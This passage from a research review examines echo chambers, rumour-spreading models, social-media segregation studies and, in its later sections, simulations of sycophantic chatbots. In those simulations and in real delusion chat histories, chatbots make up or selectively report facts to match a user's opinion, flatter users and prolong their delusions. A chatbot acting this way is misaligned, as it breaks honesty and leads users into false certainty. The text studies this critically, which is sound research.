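If people verify half of the opposing messages and none of the agreeable ones, this simplifies to 3 − 2β. When people meet both groups equally often, β is 0.5 and two people believe the truth for each one who believes the rumour. As in the usual worry about echo chambers, the ratio falls to 1.2 at β = 0.9, because people who lean towards the rumour now seldom hear anything they would check.

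But homophily can also change how much people check. A person who knows that nearly all their contacts share their leaning learns little from hearing one of them agree, and so has more reason to verify the message. If checking is easy enough that people verify agreeable messages as well as opposing ones, this effect can offset or even outweigh the first. Merlino and colleagues give an example in which the two cancel exactly. In a variant that limits how many messages anyone can successfully verify, greater homophily increases the share of people who believe the truth when checking is easy, and decreases it when checking is harder.

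The beneficial effect requires people to know how one-sided their circle is and discount what they hear accordingly. People in this model do so, but probably few people do in practice. Even so, whether homophily helps a false claim depends on what people do with the messages they receive. In the model of Liu and colleagues, it depended on how fast people cut ties, with weak homophily hurting the losing claim and strong homophily saving it. Neither model supports a general rule that more homophily means more false belief.

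### Measuring segregation on real platforms

A researcher who wants to compare such models with a real network needs to know how divided the network is at a given time, usually from a small and noisy sample of its ties. Luo, Nettasinghe and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Echo Chambers and Segregation in Social Networks*, propose to do this with a Markov bridge. An ordinary Markov chain starts from a known state and can end anywhere. A Markov bridge has a fixed end as well as a fixed start, so the chance of each step also depends on whether the end is still within reach:

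P(a to b, given end c) = P(a to b) × P(b to c in the time left after this step) / P(a to c in all the time left)

For example, if a network must be fully divided by election day but is still well mixed a week before, the formula makes large steps towards division more likely.

Luo and colleagues tested this on about 7 million tweets from the month before the 2020 US election. They assigned users to the party whose politicians they retweeted more often, and calculated the daily share of these retweets that stayed within the user's own party. Their method treats that share as a noisy measurement of the true level of segregation and updates its estimate daily. The method's mean squared error was 10% lower than that of a standard method with no fixed end.

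This is useful for tracking a network, but it isn't evidence that segregation rises before elections, because Luo and colleagues set the end state to the maximum in the expectation of a peak on election day. Their score is also bound to be fairly high. They define a user's party as the one the user retweets more, so every user they include retweets that party more than half the time over the whole month.

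Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2021), in *The echo chamber effect on social media*, compared four platforms using more than 100 million posts and interactions from over a million users. They estimated each user's leaning from the news outlets the user linked to or, in the Facebook data on vaccines, from the posts the user liked. Then they compared it with the average leaning of the user's connections. On Twitter and Facebook the two were strongly correlated, and users formed clusters on both sides of the issues. Reddit and Gab each had a single community, which leaned left on Reddit and right on Gab, so users with a minority view mostly interacted with the majority. In a separate comparison, news consumption was more segregated on Facebook than on Reddit.

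Such clustering could arise because people cut ties with those who disagree, but also because they choose like-minded contacts from the start or become more like the contacts they already have. Cinelli and colleagues did not observe anyone cutting a tie. They did not observe Facebook friendships either, and counted two users as connected if both had commented on the same post. Since people tend to like and comment on posts from the same pages, some of the correlation on Facebook may come from the method. The results on how information spreads come from a simulation on these networks. Simulated messages on Twitter and Facebook mostly reached people with a leaning similar to the sender's, but the researchers did not track real messages or measure whether they changed anyone's beliefs.

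Sasahara and colleagues fitted their model to retweets from the 2010 US midterm elections. After they adjusted the strength of influence and the tolerance for disagreement, the model matched the share of closed triangles and gave a similar two-peaked pattern of differences between users. They stopped the simulation once it was as segregated as the real network. Had they let it run, every tie between users with clashing views would have disappeared, whereas some remained on Twitter. The model may therefore describe the direction of change correctly but overstate how segregated the network eventually becomes, perhaps because real users also have reasons to keep contacts they disagree with.

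Whether researchers find echo chambers depends largely on how they look for them. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 129 studies published up to the end of 2023. Studies of who interacts with whom often supported the idea of echo chambers, while studies of everything people see, including surveys of their wider media use, tended to challenge it. Both findings can be right, since a person who retweets only one party may still watch the evening news and talk to colleagues who vote for the other. The review also found that the research concentrates heavily on the United States, where having two main parties makes a split into two camps more likely than in the Netherlands, for example.

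*Coherent belief and opinion propagation produces more echo chambers* (2026) defines an echo chamber by three properties: its members think alike, they are cut off from others, and they strengthen one another's views. Existing measures capture the first two reasonably well but barely account for the third. Most measures would therefore count a group of vegetarians who mostly know other vegetarians as an echo chamber, even if they had all stopped eating meat before they met and had not become any stricter since.

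### A Facebook experiment on like-minded content

Testing whether like-minded content strengthens people's views requires changing how much of it they see. A team of academics and researchers from Meta, Facebook's parent company, did this around the 2020 US presidential election. The academics had the final say on the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. Their paper, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), first describes what American users normally saw. The median user got 50% of their content from friends, pages and groups with a similar political leaning and 15% from those with the opposite leaning. About one user in five got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources. However, political content and news each made up only about 7% of what the median user saw.

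The experiment involved 23,377 consenting users and ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. For a random half of them, Facebook moved all content from like-minded sources further down the feed, whether or not it was about politics. Such content averaged 36% of what this treatment group saw, compared with 54% for the control group. On a typical day, a treated user saw 92 items from like-minded sources instead of 143. Sources from the other side filled some of the gap, with their share rising from 21% to 28%, but sources without a clear leaning gained more.

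In surveys after the election, Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on any of the eight outcomes they had specified in advance, including ideological extremity, hostility towards the other party and belief in false claims about the election. They could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations in either direction. A change of that size would move an average person from the 50th to about the 55th percentile. None of the 272 subgroup estimates was significant either, including those for users who had seen the most like-minded content beforehand.

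Treated users did change their behaviour on the platform. They interacted less with like-minded content overall because they saw less of it but, unexpectedly, were more likely to react to each like-minded item they did see. They seem to have made up for some of the loss by paying closer attention to what remained.

*The 2020 election on Facebook*, published by CITAP, a research centre at the University of North Carolina, describes a companion experiment in which some Facebook and Instagram users saw posts in reverse chronological order instead of the order chosen by the platform's algorithm. On Facebook, they saw more content from moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences. The users' political attitudes did not change over three months.

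These results count against the idea that like-minded content on Facebook was making people noticeably more extreme at that time, but they do not rule it out. Most participants had used Facebook for years, and three months may be too short to undo the effects, although the results did not differ by how long people had been on the platform. It is also difficult to change people's minds during an election campaign, and Facebook provides only a small part of what most people hear about politics. Nyhan and colleagues also point out that increasing like-minded content might polarise people even if reducing it does not make them less polarised. They chose to reduce it because increasing it would have been harder to justify ethically.

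The experiment is a weaker test of the rumour model than it might appear. Facebook left everyone's ties in place but reduced how much content reached people through like-minded ties. The nearest equivalent in Liu and colleagues' model is to cut the transmission probability inside a separated camp by a third, say from 0.2 to 0.13. With ten ties per person and μ at 0.1, the share of the camp spreading its claim at any time would fall only from about 90% to 88%, because nearly everyone would still hear the claim again soon after dropping it. The model therefore predicts roughly a null result for people who are fully cut off from the other side. Most Facebook users weren't cut off, and the model would predict that they switch sides somewhat more often as they see more rival content.

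### How well the account holds for social networks

The echo-chamber account has its strongest support on structure. In several different models, people who drop contacts they disagree with end up in separate groups, and researchers have measured such groups on some platforms. No study has connected the two by following the same people over time, recording which ties they cut, and checking whether a losing claim then survives in one of the resulting groups. Rewiring is therefore a plausible cause of the clusters on Facebook and Twitter, but the prediction that it can help a losing claim survive remains untested.

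The account is weakest on reinforcement, which is what most people fear about echo chambers. The models here leave out growing conviction, most measures don't capture it, and the largest experiment found no sign that reducing people's exposure to like-minded content made them more moderate. Anyone who applies the account to chatbots therefore can't cite social media as a proven case of beliefs hardening in like-minded company. A chatbot might still have that effect, since it answers one person directly and at length, whereas a Facebook feed mostly shows people posts that have nothing to do with politics. But the evidence would have to come from studies of chatbots.

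## What changes when an answer is written for one person

The simplest way to add a chatbot to the rumour model is to treat it as one more resident of the town, with a tie to everyone who uses it. In the hospital example, it would have far more ties than anyone else. But Liu and colleagues wrote their rules for people, and several of those rules don't fit a chatbot.

| In the rumour model | With a chatbot |
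|---|---|
| A spreader passes the same claim to every neighbour | One system can support claim 1 to one user and claim 2 to another |
| A claim reaches people only through a neighbour who spreads it | The system can produce a claim that nobody nearby holds |
| A claim stays the same as it travels | The system composes each answer for its reader |
| Ties are mutual, and neighbours know what the other spreads | Other people see neither the question nor the answer |

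A resident in the model supports at most one claim at a time, so a chatbot that spread the alarming rumour would lose its ties to everyone who spreads the reassuring one. A real chatbot, however, can tell a worried resident about the hospital's debts and a hopeful resident about its new maternity ward. Both answers may be true. If chatbots tailor their answers this way, neither user has a reason to leave, and rewiring never starts.

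A chatbot that only supported what each user already believed would not change the rumour model's results, because in that model only ignorant people respond to what they hear. One could represent the chatbot's support by lowering μ, the chance of dropping a claim, but people would then hold the claim for longer, not more firmly.

A single population preference α for the whole town makes sense only if everyone hears the same two claims. A chatbot composes its answers, so it can present the closure as a saving to a resident who worries about taxes and as a scandal to one who distrusts the council. Both may find the same claim convincing, but for different reasons. People also change rumours as they retell them, but no resident prepares a separate version for each of a thousand neighbours, as a chatbot could.

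People in the model cut ties with a neighbour because they know that the neighbour spreads the rival claim. If a chatbot privately gives two neighbours opposite answers, neither knows it until one of them brings up the hospital. Until then they have no reason to fall out, but they can't correct each other either.

### A claim that needs no carrier

In the rumour model, a claim cannot return once nobody is spreading it. The model includes outside influence only as one reason a spreader might drop a claim, never as a reason to take one up. But a chatbot can repeat something from a distant website or make an error, and a resident may then believe that a foreign company has bought the hospital when nobody in town has said so.

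Epidemiologists have a standard way to represent this. *Cutoff for the logistic SIS epidemic model with self-infection* (2024) adds a second source of infection, such as an animal that carries the disease, to the ordinary SIS model. *Infectious Disease Modeling of Social Contagion in Networks* (Hill, Rand and colleagues, 2010) makes the same change to study behaviour, because people can pick up a habit or an idea without catching it from anyone they know. Neither paper is about chatbots, so treating the outside source as a chatbot is only an illustration, and the numbers below are invented.

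Let x be the share of the town that believes the claim, and suppose that anyone can meet anyone. This is called a mean-field model, since it replaces each person's own contacts with the population average. The share changes over time according to

dx/dt = βx(1 − x) + ε(1 − x) − μx

The first term covers people who adopt the claim from a believer, the second those who adopt it from the chatbot, and the third those who drop it. With time in weeks and μ = 0.2, people believe the claim for five weeks on average. With β = 0.1, a believer convinces at most half a person in that time, so the claim dies out without a chatbot (ε = 0).

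Now suppose that each week the chatbot convinces 2% of those who don't believe the claim, so ε = 0.02. The share of believers stops changing when the right-hand side equals zero, which simplifies to x² + 1.2x − 0.2 = 0. The positive solution is x = 0.148, so about 15% of the town ends up believing the claim. If people never discussed it, the figure would be ε / (ε + μ), or 9%. Conversation adds the other six percentage points, even though conversation alone could not keep the share from falling to zero.

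The source matters much less for a claim that already spreads well. With β at 0.4, half the town would believe the claim without any chatbot, and the same source raises this only to 54%. Such a chatbot would mainly support claims that people rarely pass on.

Hill and colleagues fitted their version to obesity, using decades of medical examinations from the Framingham Heart Study in Massachusetts. Each year, a person who was not obese had about a 2% chance of becoming obese, plus half a percentage point for each obese contact, and an obese person had a 4% chance of ceasing to be obese. Their model predicted that 42% of people would be obese in the long run. Without contagion, the 2% and 4% rates would still give 33%. Even a weak social effect can therefore add noticeably to a condition that mostly arises in other ways.

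A belief with an outside source needs no minimum level of contagiousness to persist, because the source can always bring it back. This weakens the case for the rumour model as an explanation. In that model, strong homophily allowed a losing claim to survive. If a chatbot keeps supplying both claims, both survive however people arrange their friendships, so their survival alone is not evidence of echo chambers.

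So far the chatbot has treated everyone alike. Suppose instead that each week it convinces 4% of the half of the town inclined to distrust the hospital's managers, and nobody in the other half. If people never discussed the claim, belief in it would settle at 17% in the first group and zero in the second. If everyone mixed freely, the figures would be 21% and 6%. Conversation narrows the gap slightly, but it also spreads the claim to people who would never have got it from the chatbot.

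How much the network matters depends on the balance between spontaneous adoption and contagion. *Analytic solution of Markovian epidemics without re-infections on heterogeneous networks* (2023) notes that when spontaneous adoption far outweighs contagion, each person adopts independently of everyone else. Hill and colleagues add that without contagion, people with the condition do not cluster in the network. Clustering is a less useful test for contagion when chatbots are involved. If friends already share a political outlook and a chatbot tailors its answers to that outlook, believers will cluster even if none of them ever mentioned the claim.

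### How agreement can mislead a rational user

The source term represents a chatbot convincing people at a fixed rate, but does not specify how. Several models published in 2026 describe the process inside a single conversation. They are based on assumptions about how people reason, so their results show what would follow if those assumptions were true, not the measured effects of chatbots on real users.

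The user in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) is an ideal Bayesian, someone who revises each belief by exactly the amount that probability theory prescribes. She wants to know whether a vaccine is safe, which in the model it is, and starts at 50%. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that the vaccine is dangerous, she will say so 70% of the time.
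2. The chatbot privately looks at two facts, such as the day's headlines. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it chooses the report that best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and makes one up if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
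4. The user updates her belief.

The update follows Bayes' rule. Writing H for a hypothesis about the vaccine, D for the two facts and ρ for the chatbot's report, the rule is

new belief in H ∝ p′(ρ | D) · p(D | H) · old belief in H

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The term p′ is the user's own picture of how the chatbot chooses its reports, which may be wrong. In the basic version she assumes that it always picks at random and tells the truth. Every report then multiplies her odds by 1.5 in the direction it points, because 60% is one and a half times 40%. One alarming report takes her from 50% to 60% sure that the vaccine is dangerous, a second to 69% and a third to 77%. She passes 99% once she has heard twelve more alarming reports than reassuring ones.

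In this model, a user talking to an impartial chatbot has a less than 1% chance of ever becoming at least 99% sure of the false belief through an unlucky run of facts. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each sycophancy rate and counted how many users became that sure at some point. The share rose with the sycophancy rate and reached one half when the chatbot was always sycophantic.

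The mechanism is easiest to see at that extreme. The first report supports whichever opinion the user happened to voice and moves her to 60%. This makes her more likely to voice that opinion again, and if she does, the chatbot will support it again. Under the rules, she has a 74% chance of becoming certain on that side after one report, and a 97% chance once that side is three reports ahead. She becomes certain because the chatbot repeatedly supports whatever she says, even though it does not aim to convince her.

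At lower sycophancy rates, there is a tipping point. If π is the sycophancy rate and q is the user's belief in the false claim, the next report supports the claim with probability πq + 0.4(1 − π). This is more than half when q is above 0.4 + 0.1/π. With a chatbot that is sycophantic half the time, a user tends to drift back to the truth if she is less than 60% sure of the false claim, and further from it if she is more than 60% sure. If the sycophancy rate is below one in six, there is no tipping point, and only an unlucky run of reports can mislead her. Chandra and colleagues still found more false certainty at a rate of one in ten than with an impartial chatbot, since even a little sycophancy makes such a run longer.

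Another simulated chatbot made up reports at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It also misled some users, but fewer than the sycophantic one at every rate. Inventing facts is therefore harmful in itself, and matching them to the user's opinion makes it worse.

### Truthful chatbots and wary users

In a second version of the model, the chatbot could not make things up, but it could still choose which facts to report. Fewer users ended up certain of the false belief, but their number still rose with the sycophancy rate.

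An impartial chatbot reports a fact that points the wrong way 40% of the time. If the user voices the false opinion, a truthful but sycophantic chatbot reports a fact supporting it whenever at least one of its two facts does, which happens 64% of the time. When the chatbot is always sycophantic, the tipping point moves from 50% to 71%, so the user must already be fairly sure of the false opinion before the reports work against her. But this protection depends on the chatbot having only two facts to choose from. With ten, it would find one to support the false opinion more than 99% of the time.

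Researchers measure something close to this one-sided selection in real chatbots. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), for example, defines sycophancy as giving a larger share of considerations that support the user's initial leaning than of those that oppose it, so a chatbot could be highly sycophantic without saying anything false.

Another remedy is to warn the user. Chandra and colleagues told her how the chatbot worked, except for its sycophancy rate, which she had to estimate from its reports. This helped a great deal. When the chatbot was sycophantic most of the time, she noticed and stopped trusting it, and her confidence in the false belief stayed near 50%. The risk was greatest at intermediate rates. Up to a rate of one half, she was still more likely to become certain of the false belief than with an impartial chatbot, because the reports were still informative enough to be worth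 using. A sycophantic chatbot that selected true facts was more dangerous to this wary user than one that made things up, probably because selected facts look more like ordinary evidence.

In the simulations, at most half of the users became certain of the false belief, and Chandra and colleagues note that fewer do so if they start out more confident of the truth. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* overstates these results when it describes the spiral as "structurally guaranteed, regardless of the user's initial skepticism".

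The reasoner called "ideal" in the paper's title calculates perfectly, but in the basic version she falsely assumes that the chatbot reports facts without regard to her opinion. She also consults nothing else for a hundred rounds, whereas a real user might ask a doctor or get bored by the tenth headline. Chandra and colleagues argue that if even a perfect reasoner is vulnerable, ordinary people must be too. This is plausible for people who trust a chatbot completely, but less so for people who barely listen to it. For example, someone who never changes their mind is a poor Bayesian, but no chatbot could lead them into a new false belief.

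### When the chatbot changes too

The sycophancy rate in these simulations is fixed, but in practice it may depend on the user, since people tend to reward answers they like. Paul Gallacher's *When sycophancy becomes endogenous* (2026) extends the model of Chandra and colleagues to include this dependence. According to *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026), the chatbot's sycophancy in Gallacher's model rises or falls with the user's satisfaction, while the user's belief responds to the chatbot. Gallacher found that this two-way influence speeds up the spiral and that sycophancy can develop without anyone building it in.

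Because of the tipping point, the danger could arise during a conversation even if a test at the beginning would have found almost none. Suppose a chatbot starts with a sycophancy rate of one in ten, where facts still draw every user towards the truth. If each satisfied reaction raises the rate slightly, it will eventually pass one in six, and users who are nearly certain of something false will start to drift further from the truth. At a rate of one half, so will anyone who is more than 60% sure of something false. How quickly this could happen with a real chatbot depends on whether it adapts through stored memory or through training on feedback, which takes longer.

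Some evidence from extreme cases suggests that users and chatbots influence each other. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the chat histories of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Many of them believed that the chatbot was sentient. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion, and the researchers estimated how much each endorsement raised the chance of more. A statistical model in which the user and the chatbot influenced each other fitted the histories much better than one in which the chatbot only echoed the user.

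A delusional message from the user had a strong effect on the chatbot, but the effect halved in less than half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker and lasted almost twice as long. But the largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Chandra and colleagues leave this out because their chatbot responds only to the user's latest opinion. If the simulated user begins to doubt, the chatbot immediately supports her doubts. The chatbots in these histories tended to continue the delusion, which would make it harder to escape than the simulations suggest.

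These 19 people are not typical users, since many belonged to a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. Most of the histories probably came from older systems. Mehta and colleagues also observed only the order of the messages, so something else, such as a worsening illness, could have driven both sides of the conversation.

### Drifting apart without any ties

Chandra and colleagues ran simulations to study false beliefs, which also show how users' beliefs can diverge. They plotted ten conversations with a chatbot that was sycophantic 80% of the time. All ten simulated users started out 50% confident that a vaccine was safe, had the same evidence available and reasoned in the same way. Some became nearly certain that the vaccine was safe, and others that it was dangerous.

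Users who start on opposite sides separate more predictably. Suppose Anna is 60% sure the vaccine is safe, Ben is 60% sure it is dangerous, and both use a chatbot that is always sycophantic. By the calculation above, each has a 74% chance of becoming certain of what they already leaned towards. Both do so 55% of the time, and they swap sides another 7% of the time, so they end up on opposite sides 62% of the time, even if they have never met and neither has cut a tie with anyone. With an impartial chatbot, both would almost certainly come to agree that the vaccine is safe.

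*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reaches a similar result with a user who is trying to discover a rule from examples. The user forms a hypothesis from one piece of evidence and tells the chatbot, which then supplies examples that fit the hypothesis instead of examples from the real world. The user becomes more certain but gets no closer to the truth. Two users who started with different evidence could therefore each become certain of a different rule.

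*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) describes the process with a single equation. It measures belief in log-odds, H, the logarithm of the odds that the user gives to a false claim. At H = 0 the user is undecided, at 1.1 they are 75% sure of the claim and at 2.2 they are 90% sure. Negative values mean that they lean towards the truth by the same amounts. The belief changes over time according to

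dH/dt = aH − r₂e^H + r₁e^(−H) − r₂ + r₁

Here r₁ is the rate at which the user would switch to the false view without a chatbot, and r₂ is the rate at which they would switch back. The feedback gain a is the product of two numbers, which measure how strongly the chatbot echoes the user and how much the user enjoys flattery. If either is zero, there is no feedback. A user who is immune to flattery is therefore safe from this feedback, unlike the wary user in Chandra and colleagues' model.

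If the two rates are equal, at r, the equation becomes

dH/dt = aH − 2r · sinh H

The first term pushes the user away from the middle, and pushes harder the further out they are. The second pulls them back. For small H, sinh H is nearly the same as H, so the outcome depends on whether a is larger than 2r. If it is smaller, all users return to being undecided, but if it is larger, the middle becomes unstable and even the slightest leaning grows. Because sinh H eventually rises much faster than H, the leaning stops growing where the two terms balance.

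With r at 0.5 and a at 1.5, for example, the resting points are H = 1.62 and H = −1.62. A user who starts 51% sure of the claim ends up 84% sure, and one who starts at 49% ends up at 16%. Ghosh and colleagues call such states extreme, but how extreme they are depends on the gain, a. At a = 2 users settle at 90% and 10%, while at a = 1.1 they settle at 68% and 32%, which most people would regard as an ordinary difference of opinion.

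Unlike the rumour model, this equation has a variable for how strongly someone believes a claim, so it can represent reinforcement and show why a reinforced belief is harder to correct. Ghosh and colleagues model evidence as a constant force against the false belief. When the gain a is 1.5, the resting point on the false side disappears once that force exceeds about 0.33, and the user moves to the other side. When a is 2, the threshold is 0.90. Evidence that would have changed the user's mind at the lower gain only makes them slightly less sure at the higher one. If the chatbot selects evidence to suit the user, the evidence stops opposing the belief and becomes part of the feedback.

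The equation also assumes that, when the rates are equal, a user without a chatbot always returns to 50%, however well they once knew the subject. Nobody has estimated a or r for real people, so we don't know which side of the threshold an ordinary user is on. In this account, unlike in the rumour model, friends play no part in the separation. If it were correct, people with friends on both sides would drift apart just as far as people without any.

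### What other people add

In *Teacher Knows It Best*, Ghosh and colleagues bring the friends back in. Everyone uses a chatbot and also has a fixed set of contacts. Apart from random noise, the belief of person i changes according to

dHᵢ/dt = h(Hᵢ) + J · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (Hⱼ − Hᵢ)

The function h contains the person's own tendencies, the chatbot's feedback and the evidence, as in the earlier equation. Aᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j have a tie and 0 otherwise. Each contact pulls the person towards the contact's own belief, and J sets how strongly. Nobody cuts ties, so the network does not rewire.

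Contacts can move a person towards the truth or away from it. With r at 0.5 and a at 1.5 again, and J at 0.05, imagine someone who has settled at 84% confidence in the truth. They have a few contacts who are 84% sure of the false claim and never change their minds. Two such contacts lower the person's confidence only to 77%. With three, the resting point on the true side no longer exists, and the person comes to believe the false claim. The same holds in reverse, so three well-informed friends would bring someone round to the truth when two could not. If all the contacts share the person's existing belief, they make it harder for evidence to change that belief, whether it is true or false.

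Agreement between friends doesn't make them moderate either. If Anna and Ben have only each other and the tie is weak, they keep their opposing views in somewhat milder form. If the tie's strength, J, is above about 0.17, they end up agreeing, but the chatbot's effect is no weaker, and each is 84% sure, the same as a user with no friends. Which side they choose depends on who was more convinced at the start and on chance.

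Ghosh and colleagues simulated networks of 1,000 people who began almost undecided. Left to themselves, they settled on the false belief. When a few of the best-connected people were "teachers", who gradually learned the truth and ignored everyone else's opinion, the rest followed them. The researchers also calculated that a few fast-learning teachers change the average opinion sooner than a larger number of slow ones at the same total cost, if the teachers start out more convinced of the false belief than the population is at its tipping point.

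The simulation is weaker evidence than it appears. At its switching rates, two stable beliefs would require a feedback gain of at least 1.13, but Ghosh and colleagues list a gain of 1. With those settings, each person's own tendencies lead to a single stable belief, about 77% confidence in the false claim. The rates also favour that claim, since people with neither a chatbot nor any evidence would be 67% sure of it. So the population was drawn to the only stable belief, rather than trapped in one of two, until the teachers pulled it away.

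The teachers' success is also close to automatic. Their log-odds move towards the truth at a constant speed without limit, and their pull on others grows accordingly. After 50 units of time at the simulated speed, a teacher's odds have changed by a factor of about 22,000. This pull eventually overcomes any resistance, so the model can only show how long the teachers take to bring others to the truth. With the signs reversed, the same equation would describe a few stubborn, well-connected people who lead everyone else into error.

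The rule for contacts may overstate both effects. Under this rule, the further apart two people's opinions are, the more they influence each other. Sasahara and colleagues assumed nearly the opposite in their Twitter-like model, where users ignore messages too far from their own opinion. If that is closer to how people behave, a user whom a chatbot has made very sure of something would ignore the friends best placed to correct them.

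A chatbot's user can also pass on its distortions to other people. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, adds a listener to the model of Chandra and colleagues. After talking to the chatbot, the user honestly reports what she takes to be evidence to a friend who trusts her. If the chatbot was fully sycophantic, then after ten rounds with the user the friend's belief differs by about 10% from what it would have been with an impartial chatbot. Limiting the chatbot to true facts removes around 85% of this effect. Warning the user hardly reduces it. A wary user almost never becomes certain of anything false herself, but she still passes on 85% to 95% as much distortion as a trusting one.

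The effect is more likely to come from how Konigsberg measures it than from the reason Konigsberg gives, which is that wary users sound moderate and so their friends don't challenge them. The friend in this model never challenges anyone, so that reason can't explain the numbers. A wary user who sees through a very sycophantic chatbot stays near 50%, whereas an impartial chatbot would have taught her the truth, and she would have passed it on. The measure counts this lost information as distortion. Much of what the wary user passes on may therefore be ignorance, which leaves her friend uninformed but doesn't push the two of them toward opposing beliefs.

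## Whether people sort themselves among AI systems by belief

Chatbot users come closest to rewiring when they leave a system because of its politics and switch to another. If the systems learn from their users, this switching can also change the systems.

Sorting by belief could move AI systems' answers apart. Suppose half the population holds belief +1, half holds −1, and each of two systems adopts the average belief of its users. If both systems have an even mix of users, both average 0. If instead 80% of the first system's users hold +1 and 80% of the second's hold −1, the averages are 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 and −0.6, which are 1.2 apart. A single system that fully tailored its answers to each user would give answers of +1 and −1, which are 2 apart, without anyone switching systems. Two systems would differ that much only if all users with the same belief used the same system and those with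 the opposite belief used the other.

The answers the two groups receive also differ less than the systems do. In the 80–20 case, a fifth of the people who hold +1 use the other system, so the average answer they receive is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36. The groups' answers are therefore 0.72 apart on average, although the systems are 1.2 apart. With a 60–40 split, the groups' answers are only 0.08 apart. Mild sorting therefore makes little difference unless it grows, as it would in the spiral proposed by Törnberg and colleagues.

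### Training copies of a model on opposing audiences

For the spiral to work, feedback from different audiences has to make models diverge. Törnberg and colleagues tested this with OpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from Pew's surveys that records how Democrats and Republicans answered. They trained on the 500 of 1,078 questions that divided the parties most and tested on 160 divisive questions from a separate set.

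For each training question, the model wrote eight answers, each picking one of the listed options. Fifty simulated users then chose a best and a worst answer. Simulated Democrats always preferred the option most popular among real Democrats and rejected the least popular one, and simulated Republicans did the same with Republican opinion. One copy of the model learned from a 90% Democratic audience and another from a 90% Republican one. The training method, direct preference optimisation, makes a model more likely to write the preferred answers and less likely to write the rejected ones.

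In a separate test, Törnberg and colleagues trained a single model on a balanced mixture of both parties' preferences, labelling each example with the user's party so that the model could learn to tailor its answers instead of moving to one side. The table compares the two kinds of separation on questions outside the training set.

| Model | Two copies with opposing audiences: questions answered differently | One model told the user's party: questions answered differently |
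|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% | 3–4% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 19–24% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% | Varied with the wording of the prompt |

Drift and tailoring might substitute for each other, since Mistral and Qwen show opposite patterns. The figures for opposing audiences are averages over five complete training runs, but each tailoring figure comes from only one run.

Because answers can differ without differing politically, Törnberg and colleagues also measured each answer's political margin, the share of Democrats who chose it minus the share of Republicans. In every run of every model family, the copy with the Democratic audience chose answers with a higher average margin. If the direction were random, the chance of all five runs matching the prediction would be 1 in 32. But the differences were small. The learning rates they calculated from one matched set of runs imply an average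 gap in margin of about 2 to 5 percentage points, so many of the changed answers must have had little political content or shifted in the opposite direction from the prediction.

Some of the disagreement may also be due to chance, since two copies can differ after training even if their audiences are alike. The main experiment has no pair trained on identical audiences to measure this. A smaller experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B partly fills the gap. In it, Törnberg and colleagues gradually replaced each copy's own audience with simulated users drawn from the whole survey population. If that population is about evenly divided between the parties, their results correspond roughly to these degrees of sorting:

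| Approximate split in each audience | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|
| 90–10 | 31.9% |
| 80–20 | 21.3% |
| 70–30 | 16.9% |
| 60–40 | 10.0% |
| 50–50 | 3.8% |

The 3.8% disagreement in the last row is probably due to chance, because both copies had the same kind of audience. Above that level, disagreement rises roughly in proportion to how lopsided the audiences are, as the two-system calculation predicts. Disagreement also grew with the amount of feedback, from 20.6% with 10 simulated users per question to 32.9% with 50, even though the users' opinions were no more extreme. Each of these figures comes from a single run.

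The strength of the training mattered even more. With a third of the learning rate and one pass through the data instead of two, the copies of Qwen disagreed on 3.1% of the 160 test questions (about five) and the copies of Mistral on 3.8% (about six).

Most worryingly, models can diverge even on topics that their audiences never discussed. Törnberg and colleagues removed all questions on one of four broad subjects, such as economic policy, trained the models on the rest and then tested them on the missing subject. The copies of Qwen still disagreed on 34% to 40% of questions, depending on the format of the prompt, and kept roughly two-thirds or more of their political gap. A chatbot like this could pick up a party's view on immigration from feedback about taxes. Mistral picked up views this way reliably only on economic policy and welfare, and GPT-OSS showed no consistent political direction.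 The result for foreign policy is based on only eight questions.

### From a laboratory to a market

In these experiments, the two copies in each pair began as the same model and received the same questions and candidate answers, so their audiences must have caused the consistent political difference between them. This finding is also relevant to commercial systems, because companies use related methods to train models on people's preferences.

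The size of the effect doesn't transfer to commercial chatbots. The models are far smaller than commercial ones, and Törnberg and colleagues chose divisive questions, strong training and lopsided audiences to make the effect visible. Their simulated partisans also agree with each other more than real ones do. If 55% of real Democrats favour one option and 45% another, every simulated Democrat favours the first. Companies can also balance or filter their feedback before using it, but they disclose little about whether they do.

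To see what might happen over many rounds of choice and training, Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users and four systems on a political scale from −1 to +1. Users cluster around −0.4 and +0.4, and the systems start close to 0. In each round, a system's position z changes according to

z(t + 1) = z(t) + η · [f(t) − z(t)] − κ · z(t)

Here f is the average feedback from a system's current users, η is how quickly the system learns from them, and κ is how strongly its maker pulls it back to neutral. Users prefer systems near their own position, and c measures how strong this preference is.

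In the main simulations, tiny initial differences between the systems grew and persisted, and the systems mostly kept their initial left-to-right order. When the researchers randomly shuffled the feedback between systems, users still sorted themselves as before, but no system learned from its own audience, and the divergence almost disappeared.

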